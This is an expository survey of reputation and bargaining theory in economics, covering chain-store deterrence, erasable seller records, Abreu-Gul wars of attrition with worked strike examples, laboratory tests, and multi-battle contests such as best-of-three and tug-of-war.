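An established firm often knows more about demand than newcomers do, and its behaviour may reveal some of that knowledge. *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei, 2018) gives an example with two kinds of market. A competitor that enters and faces a price war loses 1 in one kind and gains 1 in the other. If competitors think that price wars are more likely in the second kind, each war makes entry look more attractive. The established firm could then fail to keep competitors out even if it convinced everyone that it would always fight.

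In the published version, Pei (2020) proves that this problem can arise whenever commitment types are rare and the short-lived players' best reply to the commitment action depends on what the long-lived player privately knows. For some payoffs of the long-lived player, there is then an equilibrium in which it gets less than its commitment payoff, however patient it is.

The guarantee holds in some important cases, such as when only the firm knows whether its product is good or poor. In Pei's example, customers' trust is worth 2 to the firm, and effort costs the firm 1 if the product is good and 4/3 if it is poor. Customers who trust a firm that makes an effort gain 1 if the product is good and lose 1 if it is poor. If customers initially think the product is more likely good than poor, a patient firm can always make an effort and secure a payoff of about 1 with a good product or 2/3 with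 a poor one.

If customers start out pessimistic and commitment types are very rare, there is only one way to play in equilibrium. Suppose customers think there is a 30% chance that the product is good. A firm with a good product always makes an effort, while a firm with a poor one always does so with probability 3/7 and otherwise never does. Customers who see effort therefore think good and poor products equally likely. They then trust the firm about two thirds of the time, which gives it a payoff of about 1/3 if its product is good and zero if it is poor. The pessimism also keeps the firm's behaviour consistent, because a single lapse would convince customers that its product was poor.

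### Who controls the record

Online sellers can sometimes persuade unhappy customers to withdraw their reviews. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although many customers were dissatisfied. In Pei's model, an opportunistic firm can cheaply erase its latest action from its record, while an honest one always supplies high quality and never erases anything. Customers can't tell how many entries are missing.

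The ability to erase bad entries hurts the opportunistic firm. If firms last a long time, its payoff falls close to what it would get with no reputation, even when most firms are honest.

Customers can recognize an honest firm only by the length of its good record. They expect honest firms to have long records, so they distrust short ones, and trust builds slowly. But an opportunistic firm can cheaply preserve its current standing by erasing bad results, so it will pay for high quality only if trust builds quickly. In equilibrium, some opportunistic firms therefore have to give up and reveal themselves, and they earn almost nothing afterward. Since giving up is one of an opportunistic firm's best choices, building a record can't be worth more to it than giving up.

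Honest firms could agree to show only part of their records, so that short records would look less suspicious. Pei proves that this helps only if honest firms are common enough. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies erasable records in a whole population of players. Such records can't include dates or the number of past transactions, because these would reveal that entries had been erased.

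The platform that publishes the ratings may also have reasons to distort them, as *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) shows. Suppose half of all sellers are good and 90% of those get a good rating. If 10% of bad sellers also get one, a seller with a good rating has a 90% chance of being good. If the platform lets 50% of bad sellers get one, that chance drops to 64%. Buyers' reactions and the platform's interest in its commissions limit how much it will distort the ratings.

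Rewards for high ratings can do similar damage. In *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), sellers whose honest ratings would be lower manipulate their ratings to reach the category that earns a bonus, which lowers the average quality of sellers in it. The higher rating can then mean a lower chance of high quality, even though buyers fully understand what sellers are doing.

*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) adds certification as another source of assurance. Without it, a seller with no reputation can't build one if fewer than half of its items are high quality. If certification is available at a suitable cost, the seller can certify its good items, stop making false claims about the others, and gain reputation from its sales.

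### One customer who stays

One-time customers do whatever is best for them in the current round, but a permanent customer may not, because she fears what the firm will do next. Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Schmidt in which both sides get 10 if the firm cooperates and the customer makes her best reply. She can instead choose an action that gives her 9 while the firm loses, say, 7.

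The customer thinks there is an 80% chance that the firm is ordinary, a 10% chance that it always cooperates, and a 10% chance that it is a punisher. A punisher cooperates as long as the customer follows the expected pattern, but if she departs from it, her payoff is at most 1 in every later round.

Suppose she is expected to alternate between her best reply and a squeeze. If she does, she averages 9.5 a round. If she stopped squeezing, she would have a 90% chance of getting 10 a round and a 10% chance of getting at most 1, for an average of no more than 9.1. So she keeps squeezing, and the firm averages only 1.5. She is certain that the firm will cooperate if she keeps to the pattern, but she can't learn from its cooperation what would happen if she broke the pattern.

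Schmidt showed that the bound still applies if the commitment action holds the opponent to the lowest payoff that anyone could force on her, because she then has nothing worse to fear. A price war does this to a competitor, so a sufficiently patient chain store can also deter a single long-lived rival. A commitment to high quality doesn't meet the condition, because the customer gets 3 from high quality and the firm could hold her to 1.

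The bound also holds if the firm sees her choices only through noise, because the firm will sometimes punish her by mistake and she will learn how it reacts. It holds too if she thinks the firm might be a type that imposes longer and longer punishments when she doesn't make her best reply.

These results generally require the firm to be much more patient than its opponent. Wolitzky describes an example by Cripps and Thomas in which two equally patient players want the same outcome, worth 1 to each, and every other outcome is worth nothing. Each has a small chance of being committed to the action that leads to it. Both still get almost nothing in some equilibria, because a player willing to spend longer proving its intentions faces an opponent who can wait longer for proof.

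*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* finds that facing several long-lived opponents can severely restrict a dominant player's ability to build a reputation, even if the player could exploit any one of them alone.

When two players want to commit to incompatible outcomes, they can't both get their commitment payoffs, and each may try to outlast the other. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives an example in which a carpet seller asks for $10,000 and tries to seem stubborn. The buyer takes a pill that makes him keep forgetting what has happened, and offers $4,000 every time. The seller can't build a reputation with someone who won't remember it, so he accepts.

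## Two stubborn rivals who each wait for the other to give in

In the one-sided chain-store game, everyone knows the competitor's payoffs, and only the store's are in doubt. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a price war in which neither firm is sure of the other's payoffs. A single competitor can enter the store's market repeatedly during a fixed period. The store may be strong, as before, but now the competitor may be strong too, meaning that it profits from entering even if the store is certain to fight.

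As in the one-sided game, a store that shares the market even once reveals that it is weak. A strong competitor always enters, so a competitor that stays out even once also reveals that it is weak, and the store then has a monopoly for the rest of the period. Both lose money until one gives in. Kreps and Wilson compare this to the game of chicken, in which each side keeps daring the other to swerve first.

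They picture the two reputations as a point in a square. Its horizontal position is p, the probability that the store is strong, and its vertical position is q, the probability that the competitor is strong. A curve runs from the corner where both firms are certainly weak to the corner where both are certainly strong. If the firms can act at any moment, and a and b are the payoffs from the one-sided game, the curve is

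p = q^(a(1−b)/b)

With Selten's numbers, a = 3/2 and b = 1/2, the power is 1.5. If p starts at 0.10, q must be about 0.215 for the point to lie on the curve. If q is only 0.05, the competitor gives in at the start with a probability of 1 − 0.05/0.215, or about 77%. If it enters anyway, the store's belief that the competitor is strong rises to 0.215, which puts the point on the curve. If q started above 0.215, the store would instead give in with some probability.

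From then on, an ordinary firm gives in at random, at a rate that leaves its opponent just willing to keep fighting. While neither gives in, both beliefs rise and the point moves up the curve. With these numbers, the point would reach the far corner with a tenth of the period left. By then any ordinary firm would have given in, so only two strong firms could still be fighting.

At the start, an ordinary store expects about 77% of what a monopoly over the whole period would bring, and an ordinary competitor expects nothing. This kind of fight occurs only if both firms have a long future. If the store instead faced a series of competitors, all of the same type and each able to enter at most once, a weak first competitor would nearly always stay out, because it would have no later rounds in which to profit from a bluff.

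### Two demands that can't both be met

Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Waiting hurts both sides, and the first to give in gets the smaller share. Abreu and Gul (2000) showed in *Bargaining and Reputation* that bargaining takes this form when each side suspects that the other might never compromise.

Suppose a strike lasts until an employer and a union agree on how to divide a gain worth 1, and neither gets anything before then. Each may be a commitment type that always demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. An ordinary player can pretend to be one. Each player has a demand α, an initial probability z of being a commitment type, and a discount rate r, which measures how quickly delay reduces the value of its share. The two demands add up to more than 1. A player concedes by accepting the other's demand, which leaves it with 1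 minus that demand.

At any moment, each player can only wait or concede. Real negotiators can also propose a compromise, but a player who did so here would reveal that it wasn't a commitment type. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, use an argument by Roger Myerson to explain why revealing this amounts to conceding.

Suppose everyone knows that the union is ordinary, while the employer may be a commitment type. The union will put off accepting only if it thinks the employer is likely to soften soon. Each day that the employer doesn't soften, the union becomes more convinced that the employer never will, so it will accept by some date. Shortly before that date, an ordinary employer has no reason to soften, because it will soon get everything it demanded. But then the union has no reason to wait until that date, and it accepts earlier. The same argument applies to each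 earlier date, so if the players can make offers often enough, the union accepts almost immediately.

Abreu and Gul proved that the outcome is the same whatever the order and timing of offers, provided both sides can make them frequently. In the best-known earlier model of bargaining, by Ariel Rubinstein, the outcome depends on these details. If two equally patient players alternate offers and one of them faces twice as long a delay after rejecting an offer as the other does, that player gets one third of the total instead of one half, even if the delays last only seconds.

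### How fast each side gives in

If the union waits one more moment, it loses interest on the share it could have by conceding. That share is 1 minus the employer's demand, so the cost per unit of time is

r(union) × (1 − α(employer))

In return, the employer may concede during that moment. If it does, the union gets its own demand and not the smaller share, a gain of α(union) + α(employer) − 1. This is the amount by which the two demands overlap. The union is indifferent between waiting and conceding if the employer's rate of concession, multiplied by this gain, equals the cost of waiting. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. For any player i facing a player j, the rate at which i concedes is therefore

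λi = rj(1 − αi) / (αi + αj − 1)

Suppose both sides demand 0.6 of a prize worth 1, and the prize loses 1% of its value to each side per day. A side that concedes gets 0.4, and the two demands exceed the prize by 0.2, so each side concedes at a rate of 0.01 × 0.4/0.2, or 2% per day.

The formula contains the opponent's discount rate, not the player's own. If the union becomes less patient, the employer has to concede faster, because otherwise the union wouldn't be willing to wait. The loan experiments did not confirm a similar prediction.

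The opponent doesn't know which type it faces and expects a concession rate of 2% per day. Commitment types never concede, so an ordinary player has to concede faster than that, and its rate rises as its reputation grows. When the opponent believes there is a one-half probability that the player is a commitment type, an ordinary player concedes at 4% per day.

### Why the weaker side may give in immediately

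As long as a player holds out, its reputation grows exponentially at its own concession rate. Without any concession at the start, player i's reputation would reach 1 at time

Ti = −ln zi / λi

By then, an ordinary player would certainly have conceded.

Both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment. Suppose the union's reached 1 first, while the employer might still be ordinary. An ordinary employer would then have no reason to wait and would concede immediately. An ordinary union would foresee this large chance of winning and wouldn't concede just before it, so the union's reputation couldn't have been growing at the required rate.

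The reputations grow at fixed rates, so only their starting points can adjust. The player with the larger T, who would arrive late, concedes at the start with some probability. If it doesn't concede, its reputation jumps by just enough for the two to arrive together. The players can't both have a positive probability of conceding at the start, because each would then rather wait an instant to see whether the other concedes.

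In the strike example, both sides demand 0.6 and the discount rate is 1% per day. The employer is a commitment type with probability 0.02, and the union with probability 0.10.

- The employer's reputation would take 196 days to reach 1, and the union's would take 115, so the employer is weaker.
- The employer has to start from 0.10 as well. By Bayes' rule, holding out raises its reputation from 0.02 to 0.10 if the chance of its holding out is 0.02/0.10. It therefore concedes immediately with probability 0.8.
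- An ordinary union expects 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.
- An ordinary employer expects 0.40, exactly what it would get by conceding at once.

Together, the two sides get about 96% of the available value, a performance ratio of 0.96. If the employer's initial reputation were also 0.10, nobody would concede at the start and the ratio would fall to about 0.80. The better reputation wouldn't help an ordinary employer, who would still expect 0.40, but it would reduce an ordinary union's expected payoff from 0.56 to 0.40. Nearly all of the loss would come from delay, since the chance that both sides are commitment types and never agree is only 1%.

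### What makes a side weaker

The weaker side is the one with the larger T, and T depends on three things: how likely the player is to be a commitment type, how patient the two sides are and how much each demands. Using the formula for the concession rate, player i is stronger than player j if

(ln zi / ln zj) × (ri / rj) × (1 − αj)/(1 − αi) < 1

The table changes one number at a time in the strike.

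| | Employer's T | Union's T | Who may concede at once | Employer's payoff | Union's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 196 days | 115 days | Employer, probability 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Union loses 2% per day | 98 days | 115 days | Union, probability 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Union demands 0.8 | 391 days | 461 days | Union, probability 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the union is still five times as likely as the employer to be a commitment type, but its impatience makes it the weaker side. In the third row, its high demand has the same effect. Demanding 0.8 leaves the employer only 0.2, so the employer loses little by waiting, and the union has to concede slowly. Because it concedes slowly, holding out does little for its reputation. Both sides end up with less than in the original example.

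In the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) ranks the two sides in the model by their concession rates alone. This ranking is correct only if both sides are equally likely to be commitment types. In the original example, the two rates are the same, but the employer is much weaker.

### When stubbornness is very unlikely

The outcome depends on the logarithms of the players' initial reputations, so patience and demands matter more as commitment types become rarer. Suppose each side has the same small probability z of being a commitment type. Both demand 0.6, and the union loses 2% per day while the employer loses 1%. The union then concedes immediately with probability 1 − √z, which is 0.90 if z is 1% and 0.99 if z is 0.01%. The lower both reputations start, the longer they have to grow, so a faster growth rate eventually outweighs any fixed head start.

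Abreu and Gul also let players choose which commitment type to imitate. If many ordinary players make the same demand, that demand becomes weaker evidence of commitment, so in equilibrium they may spread themselves over several demands. When commitment types are very rare and come with a wide enough range of demands, an ordinary player i expects a share of about

rj / (ri + rj)

If the employer's discount rate is 1% and the union's is 2%, the employer gets about two thirds. It can do so by demanding just under two thirds, because any incompatible demand by the union would make the union's reputation grow more slowly than the employer's. They then agree almost immediately, and the shares match those in Rubinstein's model when both players face the same delay between offers.

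When both players can build reputations, neither can count on its full commitment payoff, unlike a patient firm with short-lived customers. Instead, they divide the total according to their relative patience.

Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a variant by Shinsuke Kambe, in which nobody starts out stubborn but each player may become committed to a demand after making it. The players then choose demands that add up to exactly 1 and would make their reputations reach 1 together. Player i gets

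rj ln zj / (ri ln zi + rj ln zj)

(The survey prints ln zi in the numerator, but then the shares wouldn't add up to 1.) With equal patience and probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, the employer gets 0.37 and the union 0.63. They settle without delay because they know how strong each side would be in a war of attrition.

### Bargaining with a computer that won't budge

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two participants made demands simultaneously. If the demands were incompatible, they entered a second stage in which the demands stayed fixed and either participant could concede at any moment. In some sessions, the opponent could be a person or a computer that always made the same demand and never conceded, and participants couldn't tell which they faced. In the control sessions, the opponent was always a person.

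Participants made the computer's demand more often when they might be facing a computer than in the control sessions. This supports the model's central idea that ordinary players imitate stubborn ones. But many still asked for an equal split. Participants also made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer.

Embrey and colleagues also found evidence of "complementary" types, whose first demand gives the stubborn type what it wants. Abreu and Sethi had predicted such types in an evolutionary model. If a population includes people who always demand 0.6, it should also include people who always demand 0.4. Both kinds can survive because they agree immediately when they meet and avoid the effort of working out a cleverer strategy.

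The longer conflicts could mean that participants suspected one another of being stubborn even without a computer, much like the "homemade" beliefs in the loan experiments. A 1979 experiment by Roth and Malouf suggests where such stubbornness might come from. Pairs of participants divided the chance of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always agreed on equal chances. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75% chance for the participant with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings equal. Each side could regard its preferred division as fair, and so could reasonably suspect the other of refusing to abandon its own.

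Many of Roth and Malouf's participants agreed only shortly before the deadline, and some never agreed. Fanning later extended Abreu and Gul's model to negotiations that end at an uncertain time within a known period. In his version, some agreements come at the start, few in the middle and a burst near the end. The expected loss from waiting is low in the middle, so players concede slowly, and it rises sharply as the deadline approaches.

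An outside option can remove the reason to seem stubborn. Suppose two players are dividing a gain worth 1. Each demands 0.6 but would accept an equal split if both were known to be ordinary, and each can get 0.45 by walking away. A player convinced that the other will never budge leaves with 0.45 instead of conceding for 0.4, so pretending to be a commitment type can't win 0.6. Compte and Jehiel showed that ordinary players in this position agree at once, as they would if no player were truly stubborn. Fanning and Wolitzky report that when researchers added outside options to the laboratory game, participants imitated aggressive computers less often but walked away so often that the total payoff didn't improve.

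People also seem to vary in their willingness to imitate stubborn types. In an experiment by Malik, Mihm and colleagues (*Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*), men imitated them more often than women did when participants didn't know each other's gender. The difference disappeared when they did know.

These experiments give stronger support for the incentive to imitate commitment types than for the model's exact rates of concession. In the model, even a small change in an offer should show that the player isn't a commitment type and end the contest. This prediction clearly fails outside the simplified two-stage design. When participants can revise their offers freely, a small change doesn't lead to immediate agreement.

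### One reputation in two disputes

An employer may face two unions at once, and each union can see what happens in the other dispute. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) analyse a war of attrition in which one central player bargains with two others. The central player is either a commitment type in both disputes or ordinary in both. Everyone demands the same share and is equally patient.

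An employer that concedes to one union shows that it is ordinary. It then has nothing to gain by holding out against the other union, so it concedes to both at once.

Suppose the probability of being a commitment type is 0.40 for union A, 0.10 for the employer and 0.05 for union B. Each dispute is over a gain of 1, every party demands 0.6, and delay reduces everyone's payoff by 1% per day. If the disputes were separate, the employer would concede to A immediately with probability 0.75, and B would concede to the employer immediately with probability 0.5. Linking the disputes changes three things.

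At the beginning, A strictly prefers to wait. The employer concedes at the usual rate of 2% per day, which alone makes waiting worthwhile for A. A can also gain if B concedes, because the employer would then have a lower reputation than A and would probably concede.

Second, B has to concede faster. Each day of waiting costs the employer interest on two smaller shares, one from each union, but only B might concede to it. To keep an ordinary employer willing to wait, B has to concede at 4% per day, so B's reputation grows twice as fast as usual.

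Third, the employer may have to concede at the start. A joins in only when the other two reputations have risen to match its own, and both must reach that level at the same time. B's takes 52 days to rise from 0.05 to 0.40, while the employer's would take 69 days to rise from 0.10. To reach 0.40 at the same time as B, the employer concedes to both unions immediately with probability 0.29, even though it is twice as likely as B to be a commitment type.

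| Ordinary player's expected payoff | Separate disputes | Linked disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Union A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Union B | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Employer, both disputes together | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The employer loses its advantage over B, and B benefits from a fight that mostly concerns A. B gains more if the dispute with A is larger. If the gain at stake with A were 3 instead of 1, the employer would concede immediately with probability 0.58, and B's expected payoff would be about 0.52.

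Linking the disputes never makes the employer better off than it would be in two separate ones. It changes payoffs only if one union starts with a higher reputation than both other players, and that union is then always worse off. If the employer starts in the middle, as here, it is worse off too. If the employer starts with the lowest reputation, or level with the weaker union, its total payoff stays the same and the weaker union gains at the stronger one's expense.

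The effect persists even when commitment types are rare. If all three probabilities shrink towards zero in the same proportions, the employer in the example still loses 0.1. The employer can also lose without conceding at the start. If A's probability were 0.20, the employer and B would catch up with A at the same moment, and neither would concede immediately. But the employer would still miss out on the immediate concession B would have made in a separate dispute.

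The chain store profits from having a single reputation across many towns because its competitors have none. Here both unions may also be commitment types, and the employer can't give way to the stronger union without also giving way to the weaker one.

Holding the negotiations one after the other doesn't solve the problem. Even if all three players start with the same reputation, the employer may have to concede immediately in the first negotiation because of its interest in the second. Secrecy can also weaken the employer's position. If a union learns that the employer has settled elsewhere but not who gave in, the settlement makes the employer look less stubborn, because commitment types never concede. An ordinary employer may have to concede immediately as a result.

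Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that the same logic could explain why creditors with small claims sometimes extract generous terms from a government that is also negotiating with larger creditors. They offer this as an illustration and don't test it with data. Real creditors also differ in their legal rights and in how long they can wait, and either difference could produce the same result.

### Mediators, courts and ultimatums

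Delay wastes value. A mediator could try to shorten it by asking each side privately whether it would accept a compromise, and announcing the compromise only if both say yes. Fanning found that this kind of mediation can help only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both sides have accepted. Otherwise, silence would always mean that someone had refused, and an ordinary player could refuse, appear to be a commitment type and wait for the other to concede.

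*Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) extends Abreu and Gul's model by letting a court or an arbitrator impose a decision. The claimant and the defendant may each be justified, and a justified party never concedes. A justified claimant gets chances to issue an ultimatum at random times and always takes them. An unjustified claimant can bluff by issuing an ultimatum at any time. The defendant then either gives in or lets the court decide. The court always sides with a justified party against an unjustified one. Issuing an ultimatum and answering it in court are both costly.

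The right to issue ultimatums may hurt a claimant who doesn't use it. Such a claimant may look weak, because a justified one would probably have issued an ultimatum by now. The damage depends on how often unjustified claimants bluff. In equilibrium, they bluff just often enough to leave an unjustified defendant indifferent between giving in and going to court.

Suppose a justified claimant would issue an ultimatum at a rate of 1% per day and the defendant is indifferent when 60% of ultimatums come from justified claimants. Without ultimatums, the claimant's reputation would grow by 2% per day. With ultimatums, and while bluffing continues, a reputation of 0.10 grows by only about 1.2% per day, while a reputation of 0.80 grows by about 2.3%. Growth is faster at 0.80 because most of the few remaining unjustified claimants would be expected to bluff soon, so silence raises the claimant's reputation.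 Once the defendant's reputation is high enough, bluffing is too risky and stops. From then on, silence only slows the growth of the claimant's reputation.

The opportunity to issue ultimatums can therefore help an unjustified claimant only if its initial reputation is neither very low nor very high, and with some costs it never helps. When justified parties are very rare, it can only hurt. If both sides can choose from a wide range of demands, an unjustified claimant then gets about

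r(defendant) / (m + r(defendant))

where m is the claimant's discount rate or the rate at which chances to issue ultimatums arrive, whichever is larger. Suppose both discount rates are 1% per day. If the chances arrive at 1% per day or less, the claimant gets one half, as it would without them. If they arrive at 3% per day, it gets only one quarter.

American states differ on which threats lawyers may make in settlement talks. California, Illinois and Texas forbid threats of disciplinary or criminal action, New York forbids only criminal threats, and Michigan has no rule. Supporters of a ban argue that such threats give the aggressor an unfair advantage. Ekmekci and Zhang show that a ban could instead protect an aggressor with a weak case, because not making a threat would no longer suggest that the case is weak.

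## Contests made of many battles

Rivals in a war of attrition decide only how long to hold out. In a tennis match, a patent race or a campaign for a presidential nomination, they also decide how hard to fight. Each battle they win counts towards a prize that only the overall winner receives.

The score in such a contest is a public tally of past results, like a department's record of star hires. It affects the odds by changing what each player can gain from the next battle, and therefore how hard each one tries. A tennis player who leads by a set is no better at tennis than before, so if two evenly matched players try equally hard, each is still equally likely to win the next set.

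Once one player is ahead, the other has less to gain from the next battle and tends to put in less effort. Economists call this the discouragement effect. In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) finds it in races, tugs-of-war, knockout tournaments and repeated fights for power, and notes that it can also make the early battles fiercer.

### A best-of-three contest

Two equally able players compete for a prize of 1, which goes to the first to win two battles. In each battle they simultaneously choose their efforts, x and y, and each player's effort is subtracted from their payoff whether they win or lose. Under the Tullock contest function, the player who chooses x wins the battle with probability x/(x + y).

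A player's stake in a battle is its continuation value after a win minus its continuation value after a loss. If the stakes are S and T, the first player chooses x to maximize S × x/(x + y) − x, and the second solves the same problem with T and y. At the best choices,

Sy/(x + y)² = 1 and Tx/(x + y)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = S/T. Efforts are proportional to stakes, so the player with stake S wins with probability S/(S + T). After subtracting its effort, its average payoff is S³/(S + T)² more than what it would have after a loss.

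Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, solve the contest by backward induction, building on work by Klumpp and Polborn. At 1–1, the third battle decides the whole prize. Each player spends 1/4 of the prize and has an even chance of winning, so each expects a net payoff of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of the prize.

At 1–0, the leader gets 1 if it wins the second battle and 1/4 if it loses, so its stake is 3/4. The laggard gets 1/4 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 1/4. The leader therefore wins the second battle with probability 3/4.

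| Score | Stakes | Efforts | Expected payoffs from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 1–0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.141 and 0.047 | 0.672 and 0.016 |
| 0–0 | 0.656 and 0.656 | 0.164 and 0.164 | 0.180 and 0.180 |

The leader has a 3/4 chance of winning the second battle and, if it loses, an even chance in the third, so it wins the contest with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8. The laggard has a 1/8 chance of winning a prize of 1, but its expected payoff is only 1/64 because its expected effort offsets most of the value of that chance.

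The two players' combined effort averages 0.64, counting the third battle only in the quarter of cases where it takes place. In a single battle for the same prize, it would be 0.5. Their total payoff would be highest, at 1, if neither made any effort, so the performance ratio of the best-of-three is 0.36.

### When the higher effort is certain to win

Without luck, the player who makes the higher effort always wins the battle. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because effort is like a bid that both players pay, win or lose. With equal stakes, neither player can settle on a fixed effort, since its rival would bid slightly more. Each instead bids a random amount, which can be anything from zero to the full stake. On average each spends half the stake and wins half the time, so each has an expected gain of zero.

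A player's expected payoff at 1–1 is therefore zero, the same as if it loses the contest. A player trailing 1–0 has nothing to gain by winning the second battle, so it gives up, and the leader wins that battle with almost no effort.

The first battle then decides the whole contest, and the players' combined effort in it averages 1. Here the discouragement effect moves all effort into the first battle without reducing the total, and the performance ratio falls to zero.

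After losing a battle, the weaker player may give up where the stronger would keep fighting. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2006) let one player value the prize more highly, which has the same effect as letting it compete at a lower cost. If the prize is worth 1 to A and 0.8 to B, A wins a single battle 60% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.2, while B's is zero. In a best-of-three, the loser of the first battle must win the second to get back to 1–1. That position is worth 0.2 to A and nothing to B, so A would keep fighting and B would give up. After losing the first battle, A wins the second only one time in eight, but from the start of the contest it has a 72% chance of winning overall.

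The general condition depends on how many wins each player still needs. Let a be that number for A and b for B, and let z be B's value of the prize as a share of A's. Both players fight only if

(b − 1)/a < z < b/(a − 1)

B gives up if z is at or below the lower limit, and A gives up if z is at or above the upper limit. There is no upper limit when A needs just one more win. At the start of a best-of-three, B gives up without a fight only if the prize is worth no more than half as much to it as to A. In a race to ten wins, B gives up at the start if z is 0.9 or less, so a small advantage in strength can guarantee a win in a long race.

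The players' expected spending can't exceed the value of the prize, but their actual spending sometimes does. Money spent in earlier battles can't be recovered, so a player who is level again may be willing to spend up to the full value of the prize a second time. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that this helps explain why wars can destroy more than either side could have won.

### Small leads in patent races

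Theorists first studied many of these questions in patent races between firms. In a 1983 model by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, each firm chooses among three levels of research effort at every stage, and its progress accumulates. In a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, firms can choose any level of effort but must take turns.

Konrad and Kovenock explain that in many models of this kind, a firm with a sufficient lead, which may be small, wins the rest of the race, sometimes without further effort. If the follower tried to catch up, the leader would increase its effort and stay ahead until the finish. The follower foresees this and drops out.

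The leader's threat to speed up resembles a chain store's threat of a price war, since in both cases the rival gives way before anyone has to carry out the threat. But everybody knows that speeding up would be worthwhile for the leader because it is closer to the patent, so its threat doesn't depend on doubt about its type, as the chain store's does.

### Prizes for single battles

Many contests also reward the winner of each battle. A Formula One driver gains from winning a Grand Prix even without becoming champion, and a firm may learn something useful from one stage of its research even if it loses the patent. Konrad and Kovenock show that these prizes keep the trailing player competing at every score.

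The table applies their results to a best-of-five contest between equal players. The overall prize is 1, each battle has a prize of 0.1, and the player who exerts more effort wins the battle.

| Score | Leader's stake | Laggard's stake | Laggard's chance in the next battle | Total effort in the battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 1.1 |
| One behind | 1.1 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.055 |
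| Two behind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.1 |

Oddly, the laggard does much better in the next battle when it is two behind than when it is one behind. At 2–0, both players are fighting only for the 0.1, because the leader would still expect to collect the full value of the overall prize if it lost the battle and the score became 2–1. At 2–1, another loss would level the score and leave the leader expecting nothing, so it fights much harder.

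Konrad and Kovenock stress that battle prizes create suspense and give a player who is far behind a real chance of winning overall. In this example, though, the suspense is mostly about who wins the next battle. A player who trails 2–0 wins the contest only about 1% of the time, because it must also win the battle at 2–1. Even if each battle prize were as large as the overall prize, the chance would be only about 6%.

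Under the Tullock rule, prizes for individual battles have a more gradual effect. In the best-of-three contest, a prize of 0.25 for each battle lowers the leader's chance of winning the second battle from 75% to 62.5%.

### The tug-of-war

In a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. Each win by the trailing player cancels one of the leader's wins, so the contest may last a very long time. Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, solved the version in which the player who exerts more effort wins each battle.

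Suppose a player must get three battles ahead to win a prize worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B, and each battle's delay multiplies the prize's value by 0.9. If the score is level, B doesn't fight. Winning would put B one ahead, but the next battle would then take so much effort that B's expected payoff would still be zero. A therefore wins three battles unopposed and takes the prize.

The players fight only at scores where B is one or two ahead. They could reach those scores only if B began with a head start. Konrad and Kovenock call these the tipping states, because a win there by the player with the advantage decides the contest.

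- When B is one ahead, A is still the stronger player. It wins the next battle 86% of the time and the whole contest 90% of the time.
- When B is two ahead, and so one battle from victory, A wins the contest only 30% of the time.

If the players are equally strong, the only tipping state in this example is a level score. They fight hard in the first battle, and the winner takes the remaining battles unopposed. If one player is stronger, distance from victory matters less as the players become more patient. In the limit, a player with even a slight advantage in strength wins without a fight unless that player is one battle from defeat.

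The procedure is slow, but it can save effort. In the unequal example, A can expect 0.73 after allowing for the delay, compared with only 0.27 from a single battle. B can expect nothing in either case. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that this could help explain why organizations send decisions through several committees and why many animals form hierarchies.

The laggard is more persistent when luck helps decide each battle. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, prove that under the Tullock rule both players make some effort until the last battle, assuming that the cost of effort rises with its square. According to their equations, a player who is one ahead makes about 1.6 times as much effort as the laggard and wins the next battle 61% of the time. A player two ahead makes 2.5 times as much effort and wins 71% of the time, and a player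 three ahead makes four times as much and wins 80%. The laggard reduces its effort, but the lead can still change hands.

A weak side may also keep fighting because defeat would be worse than an endless war. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, had in mind the American war in Vietnam, the French war in Algeria and Netscape's competition with Microsoft, where the smaller side was fighting for its existence. In their tug-of-war model, players prefer winning to no result, and no result to losing.

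Such a contest can end in a draw. If the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2, an attacker close to victory faces a defender with more at stake, so the attacker can expect no gain from pushing that far. Both sides may then stay near the middle and stop fighting. When the gain from victory is larger than the loss from defeat, a draw is possible only if the two ends are farther apart. With a gain of 2, a loss of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, they must be at least 15 battles apart.

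### When the order of wins matters

When players choose their efforts under the Tullock rule, winning the first battle helps more in a longer series. The first winner takes a best-of-three 87.5% of the time and a best-of-seven 91% of the time, and total effort is slightly lower in the longer series. If every battle were a fair coin toss, the first winner's chance would instead fall from 75% to 66%.

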